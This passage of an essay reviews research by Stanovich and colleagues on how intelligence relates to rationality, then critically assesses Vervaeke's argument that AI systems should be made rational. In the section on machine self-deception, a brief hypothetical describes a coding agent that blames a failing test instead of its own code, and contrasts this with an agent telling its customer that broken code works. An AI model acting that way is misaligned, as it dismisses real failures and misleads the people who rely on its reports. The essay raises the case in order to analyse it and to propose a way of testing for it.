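Stanovich's model builds on dual-process theories of reasoning, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) trace to the 1970s and 1980s. According to these theories, people think in two ways. Type 1 thinking is fast and automatic and needs little attention. Type 2 thinking is slow and deliberate, and depends on attention and working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it. Stanovich divides Type 2 thinking further, so his model has three parts of the mind.

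The autonomous mind produces the fast responses. The algorithmic mind does the slow work of calculating and comparing possibilities. The reflective mind determines whether a person settles for the fast response or stops to work the problem out. In Stanovich's view, intelligence tests measure the algorithmic mind and largely miss the reflective one. The tests show how well people reason when they know they have to, but not how often they reason unprompted.

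A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference between the autonomous, algorithmic and reflective minds. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, with the bat priced a dollar above the ball, and the solver has to work out the ball's price. For many people, the first answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, a response from the autonomous mind. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy for the algorithmic mind once the reflective mind engages it. Yet in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, Stanovich reports that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard failed this puzzle and others like it.

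Stanovich calls people cognitive misers because they tend to use the least demanding way of thinking available, and he considers this tendency one of two main sources of irrationality. He illustrates it with another puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. More than 80 percent of people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Most people can solve the puzzle when "cannot be determined" is not an option and they have to consider both possibilities.

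The other source of irrationality is missing knowledge of how to reason. Stanovich borrows the word "mindware" from the psychologist David Perkins for the rules and procedures of probability, logic and science that people have to learn. Suppose that a virus infects one in 1,000 people, and a test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the probability that they have the virus is one in 51, or about 2 percent, because among 1,000 people the test will pick out the one who is infected and about 50 who are not. When people are asked for this probability, their most common answer is 95 percent. Someone who has never learned to take account of how rare the virus is may give that answer even after thinking hard. Stanovich also describes "contaminated mindware", meaning acquired beliefs that make reasoning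 worse, such as superstitions.

The two sources interact. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of Stanovich, West and Toplak's 2016 book, describes three levels of learning. People who lack the relevant mindware cannot reason correctly. People who have partly learned it can succeed if they notice that their first response is doubtful and keep thinking until they replace it. For people who have practised it thoroughly, the correct response may come automatically.

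There is evidence that this last case is common among able people. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), by Valerie Thompson and colleagues, compared judgments based on statistics or logic with judgments based on prior beliefs, in problems where the two conflicted. Participants with high cognitive capacity did better when they judged by statistics or logic, and the statistical information interfered when they had to judge by belief. Participants with low capacity showed the reverse pattern. Intelligent people may therefore do better partly because their first responses are better, and not only because they correct bad ones.

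### Dysrationalia

In 1993 Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia", by analogy with dyslexia, for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. He first classified it as a learning disability. Kenneth Kavale, a researcher in special education, thought it was better described as a "thinking disorder", because it does not directly affect performance at school.

Stanovich cited as one example a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society that admits people only if they have high IQ scores. Of those who answered, 44 percent believed in astrology, 51 percent in biorhythms and 56 percent in extraterrestrial visitors. Robert Sternberg, whose definition of intelligence Legg and Hutter used, objected that nobody had conclusively proved any of these beliefs false. He also complained that Stanovich had not explained why people become dysrational or how to measure the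 condition. He worried most that psychologists would apply the label to anyone whose beliefs they did not share.

Stanovich replied that dysrationalia concerns how people form their beliefs, not what they believe. Whether someone has weighed the evidence properly does not depend on how many people agree with her. He added that people can misuse the concept of intelligence in the same way, and Sternberg used that concept himself.

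The reply is sound in principle, since a justified belief can be false and someone can believe a truth for bad reasons. But the Mensa percentages show only what the members believed, so they are weak evidence about how the members reasoned. Better evidence requires tasks in which the researcher controls the information people receive, and Stanovich's later research uses such tasks.

### Biases that track ability and biases that do not

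Psychologists usually report the link between two measures as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 0 means that there is no linear relationship between people's scores on the two measures, and a correlation of 1 means that scores on one predict scores on the other perfectly. The square of the correlation is the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for statistically.

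In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) reported seven studies in which many of the best-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These biases included framing effects, in which a change of wording changes people's choices; anchoring effects, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it; the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it; and myside bias, in which people evaluate evidence in a way that favours their own opinions.

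In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found four errors that more able people did tend to avoid. One is probability matching. If a biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, always betting on heads wins 70 percent of the bets. Matching the probabilities, by betting on heads 70 percent of the time and tails 30 percent, wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. Another error is denominator neglect, such as preferring eight winning tickets in 100 to one in ten because eight is more than one. More able people were also better at judging whether an argument was valid regardless of how believable its conclusion was, and at choosing cards in the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task.

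In one version of that task, four cards show A, K, 8 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel must have an even number on its other side. To test it, one has to turn over the A and the 5, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 5 would break the rule. About 90 percent of people get the task wrong. Many choose the 8 instead, although nothing behind it could break the rule.

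Whether ability helps with a bias depends partly on the design of the experiment. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) describes several classic effects as quite independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the problem. Stanovich and West used this design in a study of myside bias. They told some Americans that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car, and 78.4 percent wanted the United States to ban its sale. They told others the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51.4 percent thought Germany should ban its sale. Because each participant saw only one of the questions, even the most able had nothing to alert them to an inconsistency.

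If participants see both versions, the more intelligent ones are more likely to notice what the experimenter is testing and answer consistently. The two designs measure different things, so neither is the correct one. Showing each person one version tests whether people reason well without a cue, which is closer to everyday life, while showing both tests whether they can do so with one. In Stanovich's terms, performance in the first design relies more on the reflective mind, while in the second the algorithmic mind can also contribute.

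Myside bias seems to be unrelated to intelligence in a wide range of tasks. Stanovich (2013) describes studies in which people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and the size of this imbalance did not correlate with cognitive ability. The same is true of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see other people's biases more readily than one's own. In the Big Think interview *Why do smart people do dumb things?*, Stanovich says these two belong to a very small group of biases that intelligence does not reduce, "at least in a range-restricted university sample". He says most biases weaken as cognitive ability rises.

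This is more cautious than some of his earlier statements. In a Scientific American article, he claimed that people with high IQs are no less likely to be cognitive misers than people with lower ones. But in the same article he put the correlation between IQ and avoiding miserly thinking at 0.20 to 0.30, which means high scorers are somewhat less miserly on average.

### A test of rationality

Stanovich, West and Toplak developed the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) to measure rationality more broadly, and presented it in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. It has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. Some subtests cover probability and scientific reasoning, while others measure resistance to tempting wrong answers, overconfidence, financial knowledge, or belief in superstitions and conspiracy theories. Four further questionnaires cover habits of thought but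 do not count towards the score. The test assesses how well people pursue their goals, not the goals themselves.

According to Scattered Thoughts, 350 paid volunteers took the full test in a laboratory and 397 people took it online. *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of the book, describes a shorter version that has 11 of the subtests and takes most people less than two hours. The researchers gave the shorter version to 372 university students.

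The short form of the CART correlated 0.50 with cognitive ability and the full form 0.69, which surprised readers who knew Stanovich's earlier work. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie centres his criticism on this overlap in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient* (2017). He points out that the ability measure behind the higher figure consisted only of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist, and he expects that a fuller intelligence test would overlap with the CART even more. In his view, the book's own data refute the claim that intelligence tests ignore rationality.

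Ritchie overstates the overlap when he writes that the CART shares over two thirds of its variance with standard intelligence tests. The correlation was 0.695, which squared gives a shared variance of about 48 percent. He gives the correct figure of nearly 50 percent in the same sentence.

He also objects that the book does not examine whether the CART predicts anything important that an IQ score doesn't. Without such evidence, psychologists may have given a new name to something they already measure. Some such evidence exists for a different test, of decision-making competence. A 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that people who scored low on it had more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers statistically controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The same may not hold for the CART, but the result makes it harder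 to dismiss all tests of rationality as intelligence tests.

Stanovich and his co-authors give two answers. First, a high correlation leaves room for large discrepancies in individuals. Reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, yet psychologists still find dyslexia a useful concept. Second, their model predicts a substantial correlation, because people need cognitive ability both to learn mindware and to keep up the effort of replacing a tempting response. This answer is reasonable, but it removes much of the contrast between intelligence and rationality that made the earlier claims striking.

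One finding suggests that the CART measures something besides ability. People's answers to a questionnaire on open-minded thinking predicted their full CART scores better than they predicted scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Scattered Thoughts calls this result strange and raises the possibility that it reflects education or studiousness. But in an earlier study by West and colleagues, thinking dispositions accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained. A performance test may capture such dispositions better than a questionnaire does. Toplak, West and Stanovich's *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* found that puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem accounted for substantial variance in other bias tasks after controlling for the study's other measures, including intelligence.

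Stanovich wants to know how people usually think, but anyone who has studied probability can see what many of the CART's questions are testing. Scattered Thoughts makes this criticism and adds that people who can use a rule of probability in an exam may not notice when real life calls for it. The CART may therefore measure people's best reasoning more than their habits, which would also raise its correlation with IQ.

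### Attention control

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality to 331 people aged 18 to 35. The participants came from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the surrounding city of Atlanta, and about half had no college education. The researchers then estimated latent variables, statistical factors that represent what several tests have in common. Mistakes and lucky guesses that affect only one test have little effect on such a factor.

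The rationality tests were the Wason task, two tests of whether people take account of base rates, and a test of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example of the fallacy, participants read a description of a woman named Linda that fits a feminist activist. Most then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, although every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller.

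The latent correlation between general intelligence and rationality was 0.54. When the researchers forced it to equal 1, as it would if they were the same factor, their model fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests also still had something in common after the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence.

It is less clear that the shared part should be called "rationality". On one of the base-rate tests, which asked for the probability that someone with a positive test result has a disease, more able participants were further from the correct answers, perhaps because some questions left out necessary information. Burgoyne and colleagues excluded that test from the factor. Of the three remaining tests, the conjunction test contributed most and the Wason task least, so the factor mainly represents reasoning about probability.

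The scoring of the other base-rate test is open to dispute. One question is about whether Kurt, who works on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, lives in a farmhouse or a condominium. He comes from a sample in which far more people live in farmhouses, so the official answer is a farmhouse. But the researchers acknowledge that a reasonable person might consider the description about 300 times likelier to fit someone in a condominium. That would nearly cancel the base rate of roughly 332 to 1, and neither answer would be an error. Sternberg's worry about who decides what counts as irrational applies to this question too.

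The study also tested whether the overlap could be explained by attention control, the ability to keep one's thoughts and actions directed at a goal despite interference. In one test of attention control, an asterisk flashes on one side of a screen and the participant has to look away from it to identify a letter on the other side. Bias puzzles similarly require the solver to suppress a tempting answer. When the researchers accounted for attention control, the correlation between working memory and rationality fell from 0.44 to 0.10, which is not statistically significant, and the correlation between fluid intelligence and rationality fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Attention control therefore statistically explained all of the first correlation and part of the second.

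This explanation is tentative. Attention control and fluid intelligence initially correlated at 0.93, too closely for the researchers to tell them apart. They separated the two by dropping the attention test that overlapped most with fluid intelligence, so the result depends somewhat on that decision. Psychologists also disagree about what attention control is and whether it underlies intelligence. Tsukahara (2025), from the same line of research, contrasts the attention control theory with the older view that more intelligent people process information faster. If speed is the deeper cause, the link between intelligence and rationality would need a different explanation.

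### What the figure of 0.3 means

People who cite this research sometimes give the relationship between intelligence and rationality as "0.3" and sometimes as "30 percent", which are very different claims. A correlation of 0.3 means 9 percent shared variance (0.3²), while 30 percent shared variance requires a correlation of about 0.55. Both figures have support, but for different measures.

| Measure of rationality | Correlation with ability | Shared variance |
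|---|---|---|
| Myside bias | About 0 | About 0% |
| Single tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning | 0.20 to 0.35 | 4% to 12% |
| Short-form CART, university students | 0.50 | 25% |
| Latent factor, mainly probabilistic reasoning | 0.54 | 29% |
| Full CART | 0.695 | 48% |

The correlation of 0.3 comes from single tasks. In 2014, Stanovich and West gave a range of 0.20 to 0.35 for tasks such as testing hypotheses and revising probabilities, mostly in university samples. The figure of 30 percent matches the latent correlation of 0.54, and several older studies that combined scores from many tasks found similar correlations. In 1998, Stanovich and West had reported a correlation of 0.53 between a combined measure of rational thinking and SAT scores. The lower figure is still used to describe rationality in general. Makay (2019), in *Book Review*, reports Stanovich's view that the correlation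 is only small to medium, although the full test in the book under review correlated 0.695 with ability.

Measurement error explains much of the gap. A short puzzle test is a noisy measure, since a participant may misread a question or guess correctly, and noise weakens correlations. Psychologists estimate a test's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no random error. Spearman's correction then estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

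corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The table shows how large the effect can be in data from Burgoyne and colleagues. It applies the correction to the correlations between their three rationality tests and Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence in which people complete patterns. Raven's matrices had a reliability of 0.81.

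| Rationality test | Reliability | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Shared variance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates and stereotypes | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 11%, 29% |
| Conjunction fallacy | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 15%, 27% |
| Wason selection task | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 4%, 7% |

For the first two tests, the correction raises the correlation from between 0.3 and 0.4 to more than 0.5, so the same data can support either figure. The correlation for the Wason task remains low, partly because the task was so hard that participants averaged fewer than one correct answer in ten, which left little variation for ability to explain. The correction cannot make up for that lack of variation. It also makes no difference for a bias that is uncorrelated with intelligence, because dividing a correlation of zero still gives zero.

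University admissions also narrow the range of ability in student samples, which lowers correlations with ability. If students' abilities varied only two thirds as much as the general population's, a correlation of 0.30 among students would, under the usual assumptions, correspond to about 0.43 in the population. This may be one reason why the short-form CART produced a lower correlation than the full form. The missing subtests are unlikely to be the main reason, since the two forms correlate 0.97 with each other, but the researchers also used different measures of ability.

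Stanovich and West maintained that their correlations would leave room for substantial discrepancies between intelligence and rationality even after both corrections. That is true, but how common the discrepancies are depends heavily on the size of the correlation. If both qualities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 implies that about 26 percent of people with an IQ of 130 are less rational than the average person, which would be a form of dysrationalia. The proportion falls to about 10 percent at a correlation of 0.54 and about 3 percent at 0.695.

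The best evidence suggests that intelligence and rationality share between a quarter and a half of their variance when rationality is measured by probabilistic reasoning or by broad tests such as the CART. The correlation of 0.3 applies to single tasks and is not corrected for measurement error. Neither figure applies to myside bias. A broad test score can hide this bias, since a person might do well on most of the CART's 20 subtests and still judge every argument by whether she likes its conclusion.

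### From people to machines

People can score very high on intelligence tests and still reason badly in some respects, so the ability those tests measure does not guarantee rationality in every possible mind. But more intelligent people also do better on average on most of the rationality tests, so the evidence does not show that intelligence and rationality are independent. Someone who expects rationality to improve with capability can cite the same studies.

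The numerical values of these correlations cannot be applied to AI systems. A correlation describes a particular population and can differ even between groups of people, as it does between students and the general population. People have similar brains, and most participants in these studies had been to school, whereas AI systems can differ from people and from one another in how they are built and what they have learned. The data also do not extend to superintelligence, because all the participants were within the human range of intelligence.

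A correlation across people also doesn't show what will happen when one system becomes more capable. People who type fast tend to make fewer errors than slow typists because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more errors. Similarly, intelligence and rationality could be strongly correlated across people even if a particular way of making an AI system more capable left its rationality unchanged or made it worse. The correlation could also be weak even if extra training improved both.

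Stanovich's explanation of irrationality is more useful here than his correlations because it suggests what to look for in a machine. People avoid hard thinking because it takes effort, and they lack mindware because they never learned it. A machine doesn't get tired, and if it was trained on a large library, its training data may include every rule of probability in a statistics textbook. But its designers may limit the computation it uses on each problem, and it may fail to apply a rule that it can state correctly. An evaluator could therefore test separately whether a system can reason well when told to and whether it does so without being told. This would require tests on the system itself, such as the bias tests that researchers now give to language models.

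## The argument for making AI rational first

Vervaeke starts from findings like Stanovich's and adds an explanation of why intelligent minds deceive themselves. In *Ethics of AI in Context*, the abstract of a talk at the University of Toronto, Vervaeke (2018) argued that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for rationality, and that the mental shortcuts every thinking agent depends on inevitably lead to bias and self-deception. Making machines more intelligent may therefore also increase their capacity for self-deception.

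After the release of GPT-4, Vervaeke developed the argument in a video essay of almost two hours, *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take* (2023). He then worked with the publisher Shawn Coyne to turn it into a book for general readers, and the first part came out as *Mentoring the Machines* (2023). In the video *NEW AI Book*, Vervaeke and Coyne explain the title by comparing intelligent machines to children, whom people should raise rather than use as servants. Vervaeke returned to self-deception in his 2025 lecture, where he made caring the core of rationality.

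His argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence predicts rationality only weakly, so a mind can have much of one and little of the other.
2. The processes that make a mind adaptive also make it prone to self-deception.
3. More intelligence without more rationality therefore gives more capable self-deception.
4. Rationality requires caring about correcting oneself, and more intelligence does not supply this.

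Vervaeke concludes that anyone who builds intelligent machines must also work on their rationality, but he does not clearly say that rationality must come first. In a conversation on his video series, Voices with Vervaeke, he recalls predicting that building AI without "simultaneously" working on rationality would produce "highly intelligent but highly self-deceptive machines". A laboratory could do that work while continuing to make its systems more capable. He could hardly require rationality to come strictly first, because he holds that intelligence is necessary for rationality, so a system would need some intelligence before it could be rational.

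When Vervaeke does put something first, it is human wisdom. In 2018, he argued that people who build AI have an ethical obligation to become better at noticing and correcting their own errors, since they may otherwise build unnoticed biases into their machines. According to the description of the 2025 lecture, he advises us to become wiser ourselves before we try to make wise machines.

Anyone who argues that developers should hold back capability until rationality catches up therefore needs the further premise that parallel work on rationality would finish too late. This might be true if a capable, self-deceived system could do irreversible damage or resist later correction, but Vervaeke's four premises don't establish it.

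The first premise needs some correction but still holds. Vervaeke gives the correlation between intelligence and rationality as 0.3, which is right for single tasks but too low for broad tests. His argument only requires that one can be high while the other is low, and a correlation of 0.5 or 0.7 still allows that. He also suggests that the correlation is even lower for a language model, but a correlation is measured across many individuals, so a single model can't have one.

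### Why adaptive minds fool themselves

In *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, Vervaeke argues that an agent has to ignore most available information without checking it, because checking would take too long. Relevance realization is his term for homing in on what matters for one's goals. Deciding that one thing is relevant means treating other things as irrelevant, and the decision can be wrong. Insight occurs when a person realizes that something she had ignored matters. In self-deception, something striking holds her attention and she stops asking whether it is real.

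In the interview The Great Simplification (2025), Vervaeke describes an experiment in which people read two texts with the same words, one printed in black on white and the other in red and orange. They tend to judge the black-and-white one more true. Psychologists call this the fluency heuristic, and Vervaeke thinks it responds to how good a grip the mind has on its surroundings. The feeling of a good grip is usually worth trusting, but clear printing can produce it even when a statement is false.

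People cannot solve the problem by switching off the shortcuts, because they couldn't act at all without them. Knowing about a bias doesn't help much either. In Into the Impossible's *Mentoring the Machines*, Vervaeke compares it to smokers' knowledge that they should stop, which is largely useless. He thinks a complex mind tends to reorganize itself to get around any single correction, so people need several practices that offset one another's weaknesses.

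This explanation makes a good case that no limited agent can avoid error. It doesn't show how much error there has to be. Vervaeke says that even a very intelligent machine would be unable to escape certain trade-offs, such as the one between bias and variance. Bias is how far off a method is on average, and variance is how much its answers change from one sample to the next. For an estimate of a fixed quantity, the two add up:

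expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a passenger wants to estimate how late the trains on a new line usually are. The true average is 10 minutes, and the delay on a single day has a variance of 100. Trains on other lines are 8 minutes late on average. She could use the average of the delays she has seen, or the midpoint between that average and 8.

| Days observed | Plain average | Halfway to 8 |
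|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 25 = 25 | 1 + 6.25 = 7.25 |
| 400 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 + 0.06 = 1.06 |

After four days, the biased method is much better because a few unusual days affect it less, but after 400 days the unbiased method is better. The passenger faces a trade-off both times, as Vervaeke would expect, but the better method's error has fallen from 7.25 to 0.25. A system with more data and computing power may still have to accept some bias but make far fewer mistakes.

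### Whether self-deception grows with intelligence

Vervaeke has come to state the third premise more strongly over the years. In 2018, he wrote only that magnifying intelligence "may also" magnify the capacity for self-deception. In Voices with Vervaeke, he predicts that the irrationality of language models will increase even faster than their intelligence if developers don't change their approach.

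Research on people suggests that higher intelligence doesn't reduce some forms of self-deception, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that intelligence makes them worse. Most biases weaken as cognitive ability rises, while myside bias, the one closest to what people ordinarily mean by self-deception, is about equally strong at all levels of ability.

Vervaeke could reply that these studies measure how lopsided people's arguments are, not how good they are. Two people may be equally attached to a bad investment, but the more intelligent one will think of better reasons for keeping it, and her friends will find it harder to talk her out of it. This is a plausible way for intelligence to make self-deception more effective without making it more common, but it is still a conjecture about people and even more speculative when applied to machines.

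Another argument for concern is that an AI system's failures can multiply even if its self-deception does not increase. Suppose a system misjudges one plan in 20 and carries out 100 plans a month, so five go wrong. Its successor misjudges only one in 100 but carries out 5,000 a month, so 50 go wrong. The successor is more rational by any ordinary measure, yet it causes ten times as many failures, and some are probably larger because people trust it with more. This gives developers a reason to improve reliability as they expand what a system does. But the argument depends on how often a system errs and how much it is used, so it applies equally to errors that involve no self-deception.

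### What self-deception means in a machine

A father finds drugs in his son's room and persuades himself that they belong to a friend. He has evidence that they are his son's, but he avoids that conclusion because he doesn't want it to be true. This is self-deception in the ordinary sense, and it differs from both ignorance and lying.

Vervaeke applies the word to machines much more loosely. In Climbing Mount Sophia's *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, he argues that language models are irrational because they confabulate, lie and hallucinate, and do not care that they do. A model hallucinates when it produces a false statement that sounds plausible, such as the title of a book that does not exist. If the model had no information against the statement, it made an error but did not deceive itself. It may have deceived the user if it had that information and stated the opposite.

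Some of his other examples concern blind spots or human credulity. He repeats a story from Stuart Russell about Go programs far stronger than the one that had beaten the best human players. Researchers noticed that the programs had no proper concept of a group of stones, and a mid-level player who knew this beat them repeatedly, even after giving the programs a nine-stone advantage. Missing a concept is a serious weakness, but the programs did not disregard evidence that they were wrong. He also describes a man who gave GPT-4 the web address of a video and was fooled by the summary. The man was amazed, but the model had guessed the contents from the title in the address.

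Vervaeke's own theory raises a further difficulty. He argues that present systems have no meaning of their own and cannot care about the truth, and he calls what they do a pantomime of intelligence. A system without a point of view can't want a conclusion to be false, so it can't deceive itself as the father did. Vervaeke therefore has to either grant these systems more of a mind or use "self-deception" in a weaker sense when he applies it to them.

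In a less demanding sense that doesn't require feelings, a system could be said to deceive itself if it has evidence against a conclusion, discounts that evidence in favor of whatever its training rewarded, and then relies on the conclusion in its own later work. Suppose developers have trained a programming agent by rewarding finished tasks. The agent writes a program that fails a test, records in its notes that the test must be faulty, and builds three more programs that depend on the first. It has acted on a false conclusion to the detriment of its own work. If it had told its customer that the program worked but avoided using the program itself, it would have been deceiving the customer rather than itself.

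An evaluator could test for this by showing the agent the same failed test twice, once for its own program and once for a program it believes someone else wrote. If it blames the test only when the program is its own, it has something like myside bias. If it blames the test equally often in both cases, it is simply bad at judging tests.

### Whether the prediction came true

John Vervaeke says in Voices with Vervaeke that his prediction of highly intelligent but highly self-deceptive machines has come true. He deserves some credit for raising the worry in 2018, when few people had any practical reason to think about it. But he gave no date, no measure of intelligence or self-deception, and no level that would count as "highly", so it is hard to say what could have refuted the prediction. He could have said the same thing if language models made half as many false statements.

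A successful prediction is also better evidence for a theory when rival theories predicted something else. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation is often false when the model lacks the relevant facts. This explains why models invent book titles, and it doesn't require a general law connecting intelligence and self-deception.

Vervaeke's other statements give reason to doubt that either half of the prediction came true. He denies that the machines have general intelligence, because a model could score in the top tenth on a law exam and still write a poor school essay. If he is right, they are not highly intelligent in his sense, and if they can't care about truth, they are not self-deceptive in the full sense either.

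His claim that irrationality will increase faster than intelligence is better, because he offers it as an empirical test and names some of the faults, such as confabulation and self-contradiction. A researcher could give successive models the same questions, reword each question several times and count how often each model contradicts itself. "Faster" is hard to interpret, since intelligence and contradiction have no common unit, but the prediction fails if contradictions become rarer as models become more capable.

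Vervaeke makes this prediction on the condition that nothing else changes, which he calls "a big if". Developers change their training methods all the time, so he could attribute any improvement to those changes. A fair test would require deciding beforehand which changes count as continuing in the same way.

### Caring about being wrong

In Vervaeke's view, rationality is the ability to deal with the self-deception that comes with using one's intelligence. It takes some capacity to reflect on one's own thinking and a motive to do so, since an agent that doesn't care whether it is mistaken has no reason to look for mistakes. He traces this motive back to biology. A fire organizes itself, but a paramecium, a single-celled organism, also moves towards food and away from poison and so keeps itself in existence. It has needs, so some things are good or bad for it. Vervaeke thinks that caring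 about truth grew out of this more basic caring, and that only a system that makes and maintains itself (an "autopoietic" system) can care in either way.

If all this is true, further training can't make a present-day language model rational, because the model has no needs. Working on rationality would then mean building an embodied machine that is in some sense alive instead. Vervaeke accepts this, saying he doesn't think there is artificial intelligence without artificial life. He reports that several research projects are pursuing parts of this goal.

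He recommends the step with reservations. He calls it a threshold, meaning that people will have to decide whether to take it and that it won't happen by itself. They could decide against it because of the enormous cost, but they would then have increasingly powerful machines with no significant ability to correct themselves. He also expects commercial pressure to take the step, because companies want machines that can act on their own, and a machine that deceives itself becomes a problem even to itself.

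The weak point in the argument is the step from self-correction to caring. An autopilot can compare its three airspeed sensors and ignore one whose reading differs from the other two, correcting an error, yet nobody thinks the autopilot cares. The definition of epistemic rationality does not mention motives, so a system could in principle be epistemically rational without caring about anything.

Vervaeke can reply that engineers decided in advance what the autopilot should check. If ice blocks all three sensors in the same way, they will all give the same wrong speed, and the autopilot will not check whether matching readings are still reliable. Rationality in a changing world includes noticing when a check no longer applies. This is a good reply to the example, but it shows a need for broader checking, not for caring. A pilot who very much wants to live can also trust frozen sensors, and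 many people with strong myside bias presumably care about the truth.

He raises a related objection to software that monitors a language model for hallucinations. Detecting hallucinations takes good judgment, he argues, so the monitor would itself need a monitor, and checking every step would take an impossible amount of computation. Both points are correct if the aim is perfect reliability, but a single imperfect monitor can still reduce errors. If a model makes a mistake in 10 percent of its answers and the monitor catches 80 percent of those mistakes, only 2 percent of answers are wrong and undetected. This works as long as the monitor does not share the model's blind spots, which is a practical question about each pair of systems.

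The caring premise matters most for what Vervaeke hopes to achieve. He opposes writing an ethical code into the machines because he expects a machine that can transcend its own limits to override the code. He would rather get machines to care about what is true, good and beautiful, and he hopes they would then recognize how small they are compared with reality and become humble. This hope depends on the premise that caring about truth leads to humility, which nothing in the argument about self-deception supports.

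### Small worlds and large worlds

Vervaeke and other researchers have developed a companion argument that starts from a distinction the statistician Leonard Savage made in the 1950s between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of roulette, one can list every possible state, available act and consequence in advance. A large world is a situation whose possible states and relevant features cannot be listed in advance. Savage thought his theory of expected utility applied properly only to small worlds, and that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possibility beforehand.

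The walker deciding about her umbrella had two acts and two kinds of weather to consider. On a real morning, wind might break the umbrella, a neighbour might offer her a lift, or a flood might have closed the path. The calculation leaves these out until somebody adds them, and expected utility theory has no rule for choosing what to add.

Riedl and Vervaeke (2022), in *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, conclude that the axioms of rationality are a cultural tool for small worlds. People can use them once something else has reduced a large world to a small one. Herbert Simon compared bounded rationality to a pair of scissors, with the limits of the mind as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Riedl and Vervaeke think accounts of rationality under limited computing power have neglected the structure of the environment. Such accounts describe a trade-off between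 speed and accuracy. Riedl and Vervaeke add another between efficiency and robustness, because a method that suits familiar conditions perfectly may fail when conditions change. An agent in unknown territory cannot settle either trade-off in advance and has to keep adjusting both.

Reducing a large world to a small one means solving the frame problem. AI researchers first met it in the 1960s as a difficulty in logic. If a robot moves a cup, a program has to infer that the cup is in a new place, but also that the walls are the same colour and the door is still shut. Stating everything that an action leaves unchanged is tedious. Philosophers extended the name to the broader problem of how any agent can decide what is relevant without examining everything. Examining everything would take too long, since even 30 facts can be combined in 2³⁰ ways, or about a billion. A robot that considered 1,000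 combinations a second would need more than 12 days to check them all, and with 40 facts it would need about 35 years.

Vervaeke argues that reasoning cannot solve this problem because reasoning already depends on a solution to it. A sailor, a child with a kite and someone planning to watch films indoors will draw different conclusions from the statement that today will be windy. The statement has the same logical implications for all three, so logic does not determine which implications matter to each of them. Rules have a similar limitation. Being kind to a child is different from being kind to a student or a stranger, and any further rules that specify the difference need rules for their own application, so at some point a person has to see how a rule fits the case without relying on another rule.

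### The claim that no algorithm can do it

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, goes considerably further. It argues that all organisms, even bacteria, realize relevance, and that no algorithm can capture the process completely. It defines an algorithm as a finite set of symbols encoding operations that a computer can carry out, and holds that an algorithm always works in a small world defined by its rules and symbols.

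What is relevant to an agent depends on what it wants and can do. Water is like thick syrup to a paramecium, which has to drill through it, but thin and free-flowing to a porpoise, and the chemistry of water alone doesn't explain the difference. Jaeger and colleagues add that an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities it finds all keep changing one another. They argue that because none of the three is fixed before the others, no one could list all the possibilities for an algorithm to work through. They compare this to evolution, where no trait makes an organism fit in every environment.

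They also argue that only a being that can die has goals of its own. Such a being has to keep producing and repairing itself, so whatever keeps it alive is good for it. A machine's purposes come from outside it. On this view, the problem of relevance never arises for algorithms, so it is not quite right to say they fail to solve it.

The paper distinguishes between simulating a process and being one, and allows that algorithms can approximate what organisms do. If its claim is only that an algorithm can't capture relevance realization completely, one that captures it partially might still be good enough to run a company or design a weapon. People rely on weather forecasts even though the models behind them don't capture the atmosphere completely.

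If rationality in a large world requires relevance realization, and algorithms cannot do it, then developers who build ordinary computer programs can't follow the advice to make AI rational first. But such programs should then also be unable to become superintelligent in large worlds, which would remove much of the danger. Vervaeke doesn't rule out rational machines. In Into the Impossible, he says machines could in principle have the kinds of knowing that language models lack, and he would look for them in artificial organisms.

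### Whether networks learn what is relevant

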